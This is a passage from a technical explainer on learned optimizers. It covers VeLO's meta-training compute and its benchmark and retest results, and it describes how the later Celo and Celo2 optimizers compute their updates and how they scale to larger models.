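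Metz and colleagues timed about 10,000 random tasks and trained a separate neural network for each task family to predict the running time from the task's description. Timing every candidate task directly would have taken too long, because preparing a task to run on the chip can take a couple of minutes even if the computation takes seconds.

The time limit also affected which families appeared. With the 20-microsecond limit, the program chose only among fully connected networks, convolutional networks, the two kinds of autoencoder and vision Transformers. If the printed probabilities are roughly right, almost 60% of draws could not have produced a language model. If the program chose evenly among the nine families available in the other draws, about one practice task in eleven was a language model.

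Few practice tasks used networks with even 25 million weights. Metz and colleagues kept the tasks small because they expected the rule to transfer to larger ones, and they say this saved orders of magnitude of compute. The rule did transfer to some larger models, but VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models above about 500 million weights. They also describe the mix of tasks as largely guesswork, probably too varied in some areas and too thin in others. How fast a task ran on the available chips influenced the mix much more than which networks people most wanted to train.

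### Four phases in a month

Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 Google TPU chips from three generations, with a peak slightly above 4,000. Google had designed most of them for inference, which means running finished models, and they were idle in data centres around the world. One central machine held the current rule. Each worker chip fetched a copy, trained target networks with it, and sent back an estimate of the outer gradient. The central machine combined the estimates and used Adam to update the rule.

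Slow tasks caused trouble here too. The rule might have changed many times by the time a worker finished one, and the central machine discarded estimates more than about ten updates old. Each worker cycled through a set of eight tasks so that fast tasks wouldn't displace slow ones, but preparing those eight took about 40 minutes.

Metz and colleagues changed the settings by hand as the job ran, and each phase started from weights learned earlier.

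| Phase | Reason for the change | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of meta-training | Smallest tasks, runs of 200 to 20,000 steps, 131,072 tasks per outer step, about 17 days |
| 2 | Signs of overfitting to the practice tasks | Medium-sized tasks, 40,960 per outer step |
| 3 | Training diverged on some evaluation tasks | Return to an earlier saved version, 81,920 tasks per outer step |
| 4 | Poor results on long runs | Runs of up to 200,000 steps, larger tasks |

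If run lengths were still drawn on a logarithmic scale, the change in phase 4 raised the average run from about 4,300 steps to about 29,000, so the same number of runs needed almost seven times as many inner steps. About two-thirds of the runs would still have been 20,000 steps or shorter. Phase 1 had already used more than half of the month, which left less than two weeks for the later phases.

The team dedicated about 100 chips to testing saved versions of the rule, often on hundreds of tasks. They paid most attention to the tenth percentile of the results, because a rule that did reasonably well on every task tended to transfer better to large problems than one that did very well on only a few. The search therefore depended partly on people's judgment of these results. Some of these tasks also belong to VeLOdrome, the benchmark on which VeLO later did best, so the VeLOdrome results are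 weaker evidence of transfer than results on tasks that had no influence on the settings.

Metz and colleagues call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated", and they had the resources for only one run at full scale. Nobody knows how much a second run would have differed, or whether the rollback and the changes in batch size were necessary.

### From TPU-months to arithmetic

A TPU-month measures how long hardware was in use. Converting it into a number of operations takes three steps.

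A month has about 2.63 million seconds, so 4,000 TPU-months come to

$$4{,}000 \times 2.63 \times 10^6 \approx 1.05 \times 10^{10} \text{ chip-seconds}$$

The estimate of 4,000 TPU-months may be slightly too high. Reaching it in about a month would require the cluster to stay at its peak size throughout, and it was sometimes smaller.

Metz and colleagues don't say how many chips of each generation they used, and the generations differ in speed, so the total can only be a range. A TPU v2 peaks at 46 trillion operations per second, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). A TPU v4 peaks at 275 trillion, according to TechInsights' *TPUv4 Adds Large On-Chip Memory*.

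The last step adjusts for idle time. Metz and colleagues report that their cluster used less than 10% of the capacity of the chips' matrix multiplication units, which provide most of a TPU's peak speed. The final figures in the table below are therefore upper limits.

| If every chip were a | Operations at peak speed | Operations at 10% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ |
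| TPU v4 | $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ |

The inference version of the v4 has one core instead of two. If that core is as fast as each core in the full chip, a cluster of only inference chips would have done at most about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

### Was it ten times GPT-3?

Moudgil and colleagues put VeLO's meta-training at about ten times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, calculates that training the model took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations, based on six operations per parameter per token, 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

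VeLO's chip time would amount to 9.2 times as many operations as GPT-3's training, close to the figure from Moudgil and colleagues, only if every chip were a TPU v4 running at peak speed for the whole month. At 10% of peak speed, it would amount to between 0.15 and 0.92 times as many. So VeLO's meta-training probably involved less arithmetic than GPT-3's training, and perhaps much less.

The factor of ten also looks too high when compared with the training compute of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists PaLM's training at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about eight times GPT-3's. If the factor of ten were right, VeLO's month of training on mostly idle inference chips would have used more operations than PaLM's training.

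The factor of ten compares the maximum number of operations VeLO's chips could have done with the number GPT-3's training needed. Training a large language model also leaves part of a chip's capacity unused, so a fairer comparison of hardware time has to include that unused capacity, which the GPT-3 figure omits. Patterson and colleagues measured the speed of an ordinary Transformer on three generations of TPU, and the table shows how long GPT-3's arithmetic would take at those speeds.

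| Chip | Measured speed, operations per second | GPT-3's arithmetic, in TPU-months |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 28.8 trillion | about 4,100 |
| TPU v3 | 61 trillion | about 2,000 |
| TPU v4 | 93 trillion | about 1,300 |

By this rough measure, training VeLO took one to three times as much hardware time as training GPT-3 would have, though it required less arithmetic. The comparison is rough because GPT-3 was trained on Nvidia GPUs and a model of its size would run at somewhat different speeds.

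The gap comes from the small size of the practice tasks. A TPU's matrix units multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and a layer 32 units wide fills only a small part of a block. Metz and colleagues found that the chips were often idle while waiting for data from memory, and did no useful work while new tasks were being prepared. GPUs were even less efficient, because starting each small operation took longer than running it.

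The choice of unit also changes the comparison with Celo2. VeLO used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours. Celo2 took an estimated $9 \times 10^{14}$ operations, and VeLO could have taken up to 50 million times as many if its chips were all v2, or up to 300 million times as many if they were all v4.

### The factor of 100 million

Metz and colleagues write that learning an optimizer took around 100 million times as much compute as most supervised learning tasks (ordinary training on labelled examples). They don't show how they got this number, but dividing VeLO's chip time by 100 million gives 105 seconds, so the typical task must be one that a single chip can finish in that time.

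The factor shrinks quickly for larger tasks. It is about 3 million for a task that takes one chip an hour, the intended maximum for VeLOdrome tasks. For GPT-3, it is between one and three in hardware time and probably below one in operations. The 100 million is therefore the ratio of the compute for one broad search to the compute for one small training run. Multiplying a large model's training compute by it would not give the compute needed to search for a better way to train that model.

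The VeLO paper concludes that learned update rules can beat the best hand-designed ones, given enough compute and data. It predicts that learned algorithms will eventually replace the other parts of machine learning that people still design, such as loss functions and the order of training data. VeLO supports this prediction less strongly, because people designed its two levels, its inputs and its practice tasks, and steered the outer loop by hand for a month.

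They also expected the compute needed for meta-training to fall by several orders of magnitude, as it had for automated searches for network designs. Possible ways to reduce it included better schedules of tasks and persistent evolution strategies, a method they had chosen not to use for VeLO. Meta-training on narrow tasks already took little compute. On the small mixture of tasks they had used to compare designs, it took a couple of hours on four TPUs. That mixture was almost the same as Celo2's practice tasks.

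## How well VeLO worked on new tasks and larger models

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on small tasks similar to its practice tasks, on larger standard workloads, and on kinds of training that meta-training had not covered. It did very well on the small tasks and about as well as tuned optimizers on many of the others, but it did worse on very large models and long runs. A year later, Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO and concluded that it trained networks no faster than hand-designed optimizers with default settings. The two teams used different baselines and measured performance differently, which explains much of the disagreement.

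### The 83 small tasks

Metz and colleagues built a benchmark called VeLOdrome. Its main version has 83 tasks, including image classifiers, autoencoders and language models, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. The tasks resemble those in meta-training, but people chose their widths, depths and datasets, so they look more like networks someone might train in practice.

The tasks were short enough that the team could tune the competing optimizers separately on each one, while VeLO ran without tuning. They tried about 15 learning rates for each of 15 hand-designed optimizers. For NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, they also tried 1,000 combinations of settings per task. These settings included weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero, and a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve.

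Losses on different tasks aren't comparable, so the team converted them into training time. They trained each network with VeLO for 10,000 steps, then counted how many steps Adam needed at its best learning rate to reach the same loss. If Adam needed 40,000 steps, VeLO's speedup was 4. The Adam runs stopped at 300,000 steps, so the largest speedup they could measure was 30.

VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 tasks, more than 4 times faster on about half of them, and more than 16 times faster on 14%. It also beat the best of the 1,000 NAdamW trials on over 85% of the tasks. VeLO's worst result relative to the baselines was on a recurrent language model with a large vocabulary, where it still came second.

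### How much the baseline matters

The Adam runs behind these speedups used a constant learning rate. VeLO's loss drops sharply just before the planned end of a run, and people who train with Adam usually get a similar drop by lowering the learning rate as the run finishes. With a constant rate, Adam can take many more steps to reach the same loss, so part of VeLO's speedup comes from comparing it with Adam without a schedule.

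Metz and colleagues repeated the comparison against a stronger reference: the best of constant-rate Adam, Adam with either of two decaying schedules, and a variant called RAdam. The table compares VeLO with the NAdamW search and with OptList, a list of ten settings found by an earlier automated search. The figures include failures that didn't occur on the main 83 tasks, so they probably cover the full benchmark of 109.

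| Measure | VeLO, no tuning | Best of 10 OptList settings | Best of 1,000 NAdamW trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speedup over constant-rate Adam | 3.25 | 1.60 | 2.70 |
| Mean speedup over constant-rate Adam | 7.10 | 3.76 | 7.74 |
| Median speedup over the stronger reference | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Mean speedup over the stronger reference | 5.05 | 2.09 | 5.24 |
| Average training time, constant-rate Adam = 1 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

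The stronger reference lowers VeLO's median speedup by a third. This reference was still not very demanding, since its exponential schedule only halved the learning rate over the first 10,000 steps. NAdamW with a cosine schedule and heavy tuning came close to VeLO's median speedup and slightly exceeded its mean, but the tuning took 1,000 runs per task. The best single NAdamW setting, used unchanged on every task, had a median speedup of only 1.44 over constant-rate Adam. VeLO therefore offered a large benefit mainly to people who would not tune their optimizer.

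VeLO looks much worse in the last row of the table, which averages the time each optimizer needed relative to Adam, with the worst cases capped at 10. Its average of 1.02 means that it saved no time overall by this measure. It hit the cap on at least 5% of the tasks, and those tasks account for about half of its average.

In the extended set of tasks, VeLO did poorly at training other learned optimizers and at training with gradients estimated by evolution strategies, even though its meta-training had included both kinds of task.

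Reported speedups for hand-designed optimizers also vary widely. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists speedups for Muon over AdamW from about 1.1 to 2 times.

### Larger workloads and unfamiliar tasks

MLCommons, an industry consortium, was developing a benchmark for training algorithms, now called AlgoPerf. Metz and colleagues ran VeLO on six early workloads from this benchmark, each a fixed combination of network, dataset and objective. All six were much larger than the practice tasks. They compared VeLO with 20 trials of Adam that varied the learning rate and weight decay. Every trial used a warm-up and cosine decay for the learning rate. This was a fairer baseline than Adam with a constant learning rate, and the benchmark's organizers had already narrowed the range of settings to ones that worked well.

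VeLO reached a lower training loss than all 20 Adam trials on three workloads: a vision Transformer, a German-to-English translation model and the speech recognizer DeepSpeech. It roughly equalled the best trial on a second speech model and on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On a graph network, which predicts properties of molecules from their atoms and bonds, it ranked near the middle of the 20 trials.

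Its results on held-out data were also good, except on ResNet-50, where it overfitted badly. The network learned its training images well but did much worse on new ones. In a later experiment on the translation workload, the team gave Adam 100 tuning trials and Adam beat VeLO, a change they attribute to the larger search.

VeLO also worked on several kinds of training that it had never practised:

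- On two NeRF tasks, in which a network learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs, it beat optimizers with tuned learning rates and was comparable to the 1,000-trial NAdamW search.
- In distillation, where a small network learns to copy a larger one, it beat the published baseline at every training length.
- On an object detector called Faster R-CNN, it reached a lower training loss than the usual SGD schedule.
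- On a 200-million-weight Transformer that plays 46 Atari games, it did about as well as tuned Adam.
- On a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals, 46,000 steps with VeLO gave a lower training loss than 184,000 steps with tuned Adam.

The crystal network trained with VeLO initially did worse on test data than the one trained with Adam. It did better once the team limited the size of the gradients they fed to VeLO, the kind of manual fix VeLO was supposed to make unnecessary. The team also had to adjust the longer distillation runs, raising the batch size to about 65,000 images to keep the number of steps within VeLO's range.

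These results are good evidence of transfer between tasks, because none of the many networks VeLO was trained on represented scenes, detected objects or processed graphs.

### Model size

VeLO matched or beat Adam on "Base"-size vision Transformers. It began to fall behind at the "Large" size (about 300 million weights) and was clearly worse at the "Huge" size (650 million). The Adam baseline was very strong because researchers had been tuning it by hand for more than a year.

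VeLO had more trouble with language models. On a model with 100 million weights, many runs diverged because the signals inside the network kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them accurately. A small amount of weight decay fixed this but added a setting to tune. With this change, VeLO did better than Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, at small batch sizes but worse at very large ones. A model with 300 million weights trained about as well with VeLO as with tuned Adafactor.

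The largest test was a single run of an 8-billion-weight language model on 160 billion tokens. Training was unstable even with weight decay. VeLO progressed more slowly per step than an untuned Adafactor run, even though VeLO used batches four times as large.

Metz and colleagues put the limit at about 500 million weights and attribute it to the small size of the practice tasks. But the software for the language models also handled each layer separately, which cut the links between VeLO's LSTM copies. VeLO had relied on those links throughout meta-training, so the language-model tests may understate what it could do.

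In another experiment, the team varied only the width of the target network and trained for 10,000 steps each time. On Transformers, VeLO kept a steady lead over Adam as the width grew, and a 10-million-weight model trained with VeLO beat a 100-million-weight model trained with Adam. On autoencoders and fully connected image classifiers, Adam matched or overtook VeLO at large widths. Those two families had been more common in meta-training than language Transformers, so how common a family was in meta-training doesn't explain how well VeLO scaled on it. The 500 million figure is better read as a rough summary of several tests than as a fixed threshold.

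### Run length and restarts

VeLO's results got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest run in its meta-training, and worse still beyond that. On the crystal network, it was far better than tuned Adam up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, it lost its lead and reached a higher loss than in shorter runs.

The link to meta-training is clearer for run length than for model size, because the team could compare VeLO before and after the last phase of meta-training. The earlier version, which had been meta-trained only on shorter runs, became unstable on some tasks in runs of up to 100,000 steps, and the last phase removed this instability. Another remedy, which took less compute, was to combine the gradients from every ten steps and apply VeLO once, so that a 100,000-step run needed only 10,000 VeLO updates. The team later released a version that does this automatically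 for runs longer than 150,000 steps.

VeLO was also poor at continuing a finished run. In meta-training, every target network had started from random weights, and every run had ended at the announced step. But people often train a finished model further on new data. Metz and colleagues tried four ways of continuing on 620 tasks, with 20,000 total steps per task. Running past the announced end gave the worst final loss in 52% of cases. Restarting VeLO from scratch on the trained network often made the loss jump.

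The best way to extend a VeLO run was to keep its stored averages and give it the new, longer total number of training steps. The final loss was worse than that of a single uninterrupted run in 54% of cases, though usually not by much. The loss also jumped when VeLO took over from Adam partway through training.

### Reinforcement learning and training itself

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions, and the data change as its behaviour changes. VeLO's training included nothing like this. Metz and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that earns rewards for moving in one direction. With VeLO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with Adam at its default settings. When the gradients came from evolution strategies instead, the robot trained with VeLO learned only to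 stand still.

The team also used VeLO to meta-train another optimizer with the same design, on about 4,000 machines. The meta-loss fell at first, but training diverged after about 500 steps. But VeLO kept improving an optimizer with the simpler 2020 design. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet achievable.

### The independent test

Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads: ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, a graph network on molecules, a network that reconstructs MRI scans, and a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. They compared it with Adam, NAdam, NAdamW and two forms of SGD with momentum. They chose one set of default values for each of these optimizers and did no tuning.

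The main question was how quickly each optimizer reached a target. To set the target for a workload, they checked every optimizer after 75% of the time budget, took its median result over repeated runs, and chose the best of these medians. They then measured the time $t_{a,w}$ that optimizer $a$ needed to reach the target on workload $w$, and divided it by the fastest optimizer's time:

$$r_{a,w} = \frac{t_{a,w}}{\min_{a'} t_{a',w}}$$

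The fastest optimizer has a ratio of 1, and one that never reaches the target has an infinite ratio. The performance profile $\rho_a(\tau)$ is the share of workloads on which optimizer $a$ has a ratio of at most $\tau$. The final score averages this share over all values of $\tau$ from 1 up to a cutoff:

$$B_a = \frac{1}{r_{\max}-1}\int_1^{r_{\max}} \rho_a(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Each of the four workloads can add at most 0.25 to the score. VeLO reached the training target within the time limit only on the molecule workload, where it took 13,215 seconds, 1.42 times Adam's 9,277. The published scores fit a cutoff ratio of about 3, which would give VeLO $(3-1.42)/2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.20$, close to the reported 0.19.

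Rezk and colleagues scored the optimizers separately on training and validation targets, measuring both time and number of steps. They also ran VeLO again after reducing the planned run length given to it as input by 25%.

| Optimizer | Training, by time | Validation, by time | Training, by steps | Validation, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, 75% of steps announced | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
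| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| SGD, both forms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adam was the fastest to all four training targets, whether they counted time or steps. VeLO had the best validation scores by time.

The number of training steps given to VeLO also affected the results. When given the full number, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but not the one for advertisements. When given 75% of that number, it reached the target for advertisements but not the one for molecules. Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO has an important setting that needs tuning for each problem. Metz and colleagues had already described the number of steps as the one setting the user has to choose, and a cosine schedule needs the same number. Rezk and colleagues added the finding that the best value to give VeLO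 might not be the true number of steps.

The evidence for this is weak on the advertising workload. The 75% run reached the target of 0.12215 at some point but finished with an average training loss of 0.1236, slightly worse than the full-length run's 0.1232. Both runs ended above the target.

### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Metz and colleagues, small tasks | Metz and colleagues, MLCommons | Rezk and colleagues |
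|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 83, similar to meta-training | 6 larger workloads | 4 larger workloads |
| Main opponent | Adam, about 15 learning rates | Adam, 20 trials | Five optimizers, one setting each |
| Adam's schedule | Constant | Warm-up and cosine decay | Warm-up and cosine decay |
| Measure | Steps Adam needs to match VeLO's final loss | Loss after a fixed number of steps | Time or steps to a target, and final loss |

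The schedule probably explains much of the gap between the fourfold speedup on small tasks and VeLO's poor training scores in the later test. Rezk and colleagues did not tune Adam, but their default settings included a warm-up and a decay, which drew on a good deal of human experience.

Adam also benefited from the timing of its learning-rate schedule. Its learning rate finished falling about three-quarters of the way through the budget, which is when Rezk and colleagues took the results that set the targets. VeLO's loss drops most sharply at the end of the planned run, so a full-length run was bound to reach a difficult target late. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because VeLO still reached only one training target when the researchers set its planned length to 75% of the steps.

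Two workloads appear in both tests, though in different versions, and the results changed on both. On ResNet-50, Metz and colleagues found that VeLO had a competitive training loss but poor validation results, while Rezk and colleagues found that it had a worse training loss than Adam but better validation accuracy. Weight decay may explain both changes, because it makes the training images harder to fit closely but usually improves results on new ones. Every Adam trial in Metz and colleagues' test used weight decay, while the Adam runs in Rezk and colleagues' test had none.

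On the molecule workload, VeLO ranked in the middle of 20 Adam trials. In the second test, it reached the lowest training loss of all six optimizers after a fixed number of steps. These findings are compatible because a result that ranks in the middle of a search can still beat the result from a single default setting.

Rezk and colleagues say they chose workloads close to VeLO's meta-training, which included residual networks, autoencoders and fully connected layers, the building blocks of the four networks they tested. However, the networks used in meta-training were tiny. Even the residual networks were considerably smaller than ResNet-18, which is itself smaller than ResNet-50. The second test therefore measured VeLO's transfer to larger models as well as its performance on network types used in meta-training.

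Scores based on reaching a target can also depend on very small differences. On the MRI workload, the validation target was a similarity score of 72.671% in the timed test and 72.659% in the test that counted steps. Adam missed the first target but was the fastest to reach the second, although its average final score was almost identical in both tests. In the *Celo* paper, Moudgil and colleagues argue that such scores require carefully designed targets for every task.

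The scores also depend on the cutoff. When Rezk and colleagues counted steps, VeLO reached two training targets, each in about 1.5 times as many steps as Adam, but scored 0.00, so the cutoff in that test was apparently close to 1.5. VeLO was the only optimizer to reach all four validation targets when they counted steps, but it scored lower than Adam.

The results on these four workloads show that VeLO doesn't reliably beat hand-designed optimizers, even untuned ones. Four workloads are too few to estimate how often it would lose, though, and none involved training a language model. The final losses also differed less than one would expect from the scores. On the advertising workload, VeLO's training loss after a fixed number of steps was 0.1229, compared with 0.1225 for Adam.

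### Better optimization or early stopping

Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO's good validation scores may come from its weaker training. Models overfit on several workloads, so an optimizer that fits the training data less closely can do better on new data, much as stopping a run early can help. VeLO also took longer per step on some workloads, about 18% longer on ImageNet, and so completed fewer steps in the same time.

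Their ImageNet results, from the runs with a time limit, allow a partial check.

| Optimizer | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 98.6% | 69.9% |
| NAdamW | 98.7% | 71.4% |
| VeLO | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| VeLO, 75% of steps announced | 95.7% | 73.2% |
| SGD with momentum | 94.2% | 66.2% |
| A tuned baseline | 92.0% | 77.5% |

VeLO fitted the training images less closely than Adam but did better on new ones. In the run with the shorter announced length, its training accuracy was even lower and its validation accuracy even higher. Early stopping would produce the same pattern. SGD also had a low training accuracy, but its validation accuracy was the worst, so fitting the training images less closely isn't enough by itself. VeLO had the same validation accuracy when every optimizer took the same number of steps, so slow steps don't explain the result. The tuned baseline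 was more than four percentage points better than either VeLO run, so VeLO's lead holds only against untuned optimizers.

On the molecule workload, VeLO reached the validation target after 59% of the time budget, but then got worse and finished below the target. To benefit, a user would have had to monitor the validation score and save the network partway through. On the MRI workload, VeLO's final score was only about 0.05 percentage points above Adam's.

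The outer loop selected VeLO for low training loss. VeLO's validation results against untuned optimizers are useful in practice, but they seem to depend partly on VeLO failing to reach low training loss, so they are weak evidence that the search found a better way to optimize.

### Later retests

*PyLO* (2025) reports a more favourable result for VeLO. On three sizes of vision Transformer, up to "Large", VeLO remained stable for 150,000 steps and was competitive with Adam on a cosine schedule. These runs were within the limits Metz and colleagues had found, about 500 million weights and 200,000 steps.

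*Celo2* tested VeLO past the size limit. Moudgil and colleagues trained language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights and report that VeLO failed to generalize to the largest. Run length can't explain the failure, because their batch size and data imply only about 12,400 steps, well within the range VeLO was trained on. However, they used VeLO in its default mode and describe tuning weight decay only for AdamW and their own optimizer. Metz and colleagues had needed weight decay to keep VeLO stable on a model less than a tenth the size of the 1.3-billion-weight one.

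On a vision Transformer trained for 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps, even though VeLO's training had included vision Transformers and ImageNet images and Celo2's had included neither. Moudgil and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning with PPO on three Atari games, where VeLO's scores levelled off far below tuned AdamW's, much as they had on the simulated robot.

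## Training a general optimizer in a few GPU-hours

VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train, or about 2.9 million chip-hours. In 2025 a group in Montreal released Celo, which took 24 GPU-hours, and in February 2026 three of its four authors released Celo2, which took 4.5 GPU-hours. Celo2 stayed stable on a larger language model than VeLO could handle. It therefore transferred better with far less meta-training, so it's unclear how much of that transfer came from meta-training.

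### Celo and its scheduler

Both systems trained on the same four tasks. In each task, a 32-unit network classifies small images of handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers, or a mix of animals and vehicles.

Celo has two learned parts. A small network computes an update for each weight separately, much like the 197-parameter rule, and a scheduler sets the step size throughout the run, so the user doesn't have to choose a learning rate. Moudgil and colleagues wanted to know which features of the architecture and the meta-training make a learned optimizer transfer, a question that had been impractical to study because of the compute needed to train VeLO. They kept VeLO's task augmentation, which randomly rescales the target network's weights.

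Celo beat tuned hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of small and medium tasks that it wasn't meta-trained on, but it did somewhat worse than VeLO and failed on large tasks. In the Celo2 paper, Moudgil and colleagues blame that failure on the scheduler, which had learned its step sizes on tiny networks.

Celo2 has no scheduler, and the user picks the learning rate. Its learned part is also much smaller than Celo's. The file of Celo's learned weights that Moudgil posted on Hugging Face (*celo / theta.state*, under the username amoudgl) is 149 kB, enough for about 37,000 numbers. The file that Moudgil and colleagues released for Celo2 is 1.83 kB.

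### One step of Celo2

At each training step, the program clips the gradient values to between -1,000 and 1,000 and updates its running averages. It keeps the same three gradient averages as VeLO, the same kind of row-and-column summaries, and an average of the squared gradient over about the last 20 steps.

The program then prepares 28 inputs for every weight, which are the 39 inputs of the 197-parameter rule without the 11 that encode how many steps have passed. It divides each kind of input by its root mean square (RMS, the square root of the average squared value) over the weight matrix. As with Adam, the overall scale of the gradients then hardly matters.

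The learned network takes the 28 numbers as input and outputs one number, the proposed change to that weight. It has two hidden layers of 8 units each. The outer loop learned only the network's 313 parameters: 232 in the first layer, 72 in the second and 9 at the output.

The next operation is Muon's orthogonalization. The proposed changes for one weight matrix form a matrix of their own, which usually acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Its singular values measure these strengths. The program scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result $X$, and repeats the following replacement five times:

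$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{\top})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

Each round replaces every singular value $s$ with $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$. After five rounds, values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 become about 0.77, 0.71 and 0.70, so directions that differed fiftyfold in strength end up nearly equal.

Finally, the program divides $X$ by its own RMS and changes the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{X}{\operatorname{rms}(X)} - \eta_t\,\lambda\,w_t$$

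The last term is weight decay, and the user sets its strength $\lambda$. The user also sets the peak learning rate. A hand-written schedule raises $\eta_t$ to that peak over the first 5% of the run, then lowers it along a cosine curve.

AdamW, not the learned rule, updates the biases and, in language models, the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each word fragment. Based on the dimensions that Moudgil and colleagues give, this table holds about 65% of the weights in their smallest language model.

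| Language model | Width | Layers | Share of weights left to AdamW | Best learning rate, Celo2 | Best learning rate, AdamW alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million weights | 384 | 6 | about 65% | 0.000464 | 0.01976 |
| 124 million | 768 | 12 | about 31% | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |
| 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 24 | about 8% | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

A simpler version, Celo2-base, applies the learned rule to every weight and leaves out the orthogonalization. It runs as fast as Adam, while full Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long. Celo2 also uses more memory, storing about five numbers per weight (including the weight itself) compared with Adam's three.

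### Why a normalized step carries over to larger models

Suppose a unit adds up $n$ inputs, each of size one, and the optimizer shifts each of the unit's $n$ weights by $\delta$ in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by $n\delta$, so the change is 64 times as large with the 2,048 inputs of the largest language model as with 32 inputs. A rule that sets its own step size learns a $\delta$ that suits narrow networks, and the same $\delta$ can make training fail in a wide one.

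Celo2's network can't learn a $\delta$ because dividing by the RMS cancels any uniform scaling of its outputs for a matrix. The outer loop can therefore shape only the pattern of changes within a matrix, and the user's learning rate sets their size. Orthogonalization also reduces how fast an update's effect grows with width. For a square update with $n$ inputs and a fixed RMS, the largest typical shift in the units' totals grows in proportion to $n$ when the update acts in a single direction, but only to $\sqrt{n}$ when it acts equally in all directions. Going from 32 to 2,048 inputs then multiplies the shift by 8 instead of 64.

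The best learning rate still depends on model size. Celo2's fell by a factor of 23 between the smallest and largest language models, and AdamW's fell by a factor of about 100. Normalization moved this dependence out of the learned rule and into the learning rate, which users have to retune for each model.

A similar removal helped on long runs. One of the 11 discarded inputs was $\tanh(t/30{,}000)$, where $t$ is the step number. This input stays below 0.07 during a 2,000-step meta-training run but reaches 0.93 at step 50,000, which is outside the range the network was trained on. Celo2 has no such input and instead relies on the cosine schedule to shrink its updates near the end of a run.

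### Language models, images and games

For Celo2 on the language models, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001 and three strengths of weight decay. For AdamW, they started from settings that earlier researchers had found with larger searches, which included 13 learning rates on the smallest model, and then tuned the weight decay. They report that Celo2 did better than both AdamW and VeLO on these models, although elsewhere in the paper they call it "competitive" with them.

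AdamW may have been handicapped by the decay rate for its average of squared gradients. Its published settings use 0.999, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. For their own rule, the team changed the corresponding value to 0.95, which they describe as standard in recent language-model work, and the change lowered the loss by 0.08 in a test on Celo2-base.

The 50,000-step test used a 12-layer "Base" vision Transformer. AdamW and Celo2 each ran at seven learning rates over the same range, and Celo2 clearly beat both AdamW and VeLO. All the optimizers began to overfit once validation accuracy reached about 66%, so the late part of the test measures how well they fit the training images more than the quality of the final model.

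Huang and colleagues later ran a more careful version, using larger batches and tuning the strength of data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) for each optimizer. Celo2 reached 75.9% validation accuracy on the vision Transformer, against 74.0% for AdamW. On ResNet-50 the two tied at 75.8%. Eugene Belilovsky co-wrote both papers, so this retest isn't fully independent, but Huang and colleagues tuned thoroughly and ran each optimizer with three random seeds.

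The Atari games, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders, tested Celo2 on the very noisy gradients of reinforcement learning. The networks were small, with only two hidden layers of 64 units. Celo2 scored about as well as tuned AdamW, but it needed a different learning rate for each game, whereas AdamW did best at 0.001 in all three. That was the highest rate in the main range, so a slightly higher one might have improved AdamW's scores, although they already matched published results.

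### Is it really a millionfold increase?

Moudgil and colleagues describe the 1.3-billion-weight model as a million times larger than the practice tasks. The model card that Moudgil and colleagues published with the learned weights gives the practice network as 64 inputs, 32 hidden units and 10 outputs. That makes

$$64 \times 32 + 32 + 32 \times 10 + 10 = 2{,}410$$

weights, and 1.3 billion is about 540,000 times as many. For colour pictures the network has 6,506 weights, and the ratio is 200,000. The million is therefore too high by a factor of between two and five. The paper's other ratio, 30,000 for the vision Transformer, does fit a practice network of 2,410 weights.

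Even the corrected ratio makes the jump sound harder than it was, because the learned network processes one weight at a time, never the model as a whole. A larger model changes the statistics of the network's inputs. Those statistics depend on things like width, which grew 64-fold, and depth, which went from one hidden layer to 24 Transformer layers, so the larger model was still very different from the tasks the network was trained on.

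### What happened when parts came out

The team removed or altered parts of Celo2-base one at a time and tested each version on the 30-million-weight language model, tuning the learning rate each time.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2-base | 3.812 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
| 4 units per hidden layer | 4.128 |
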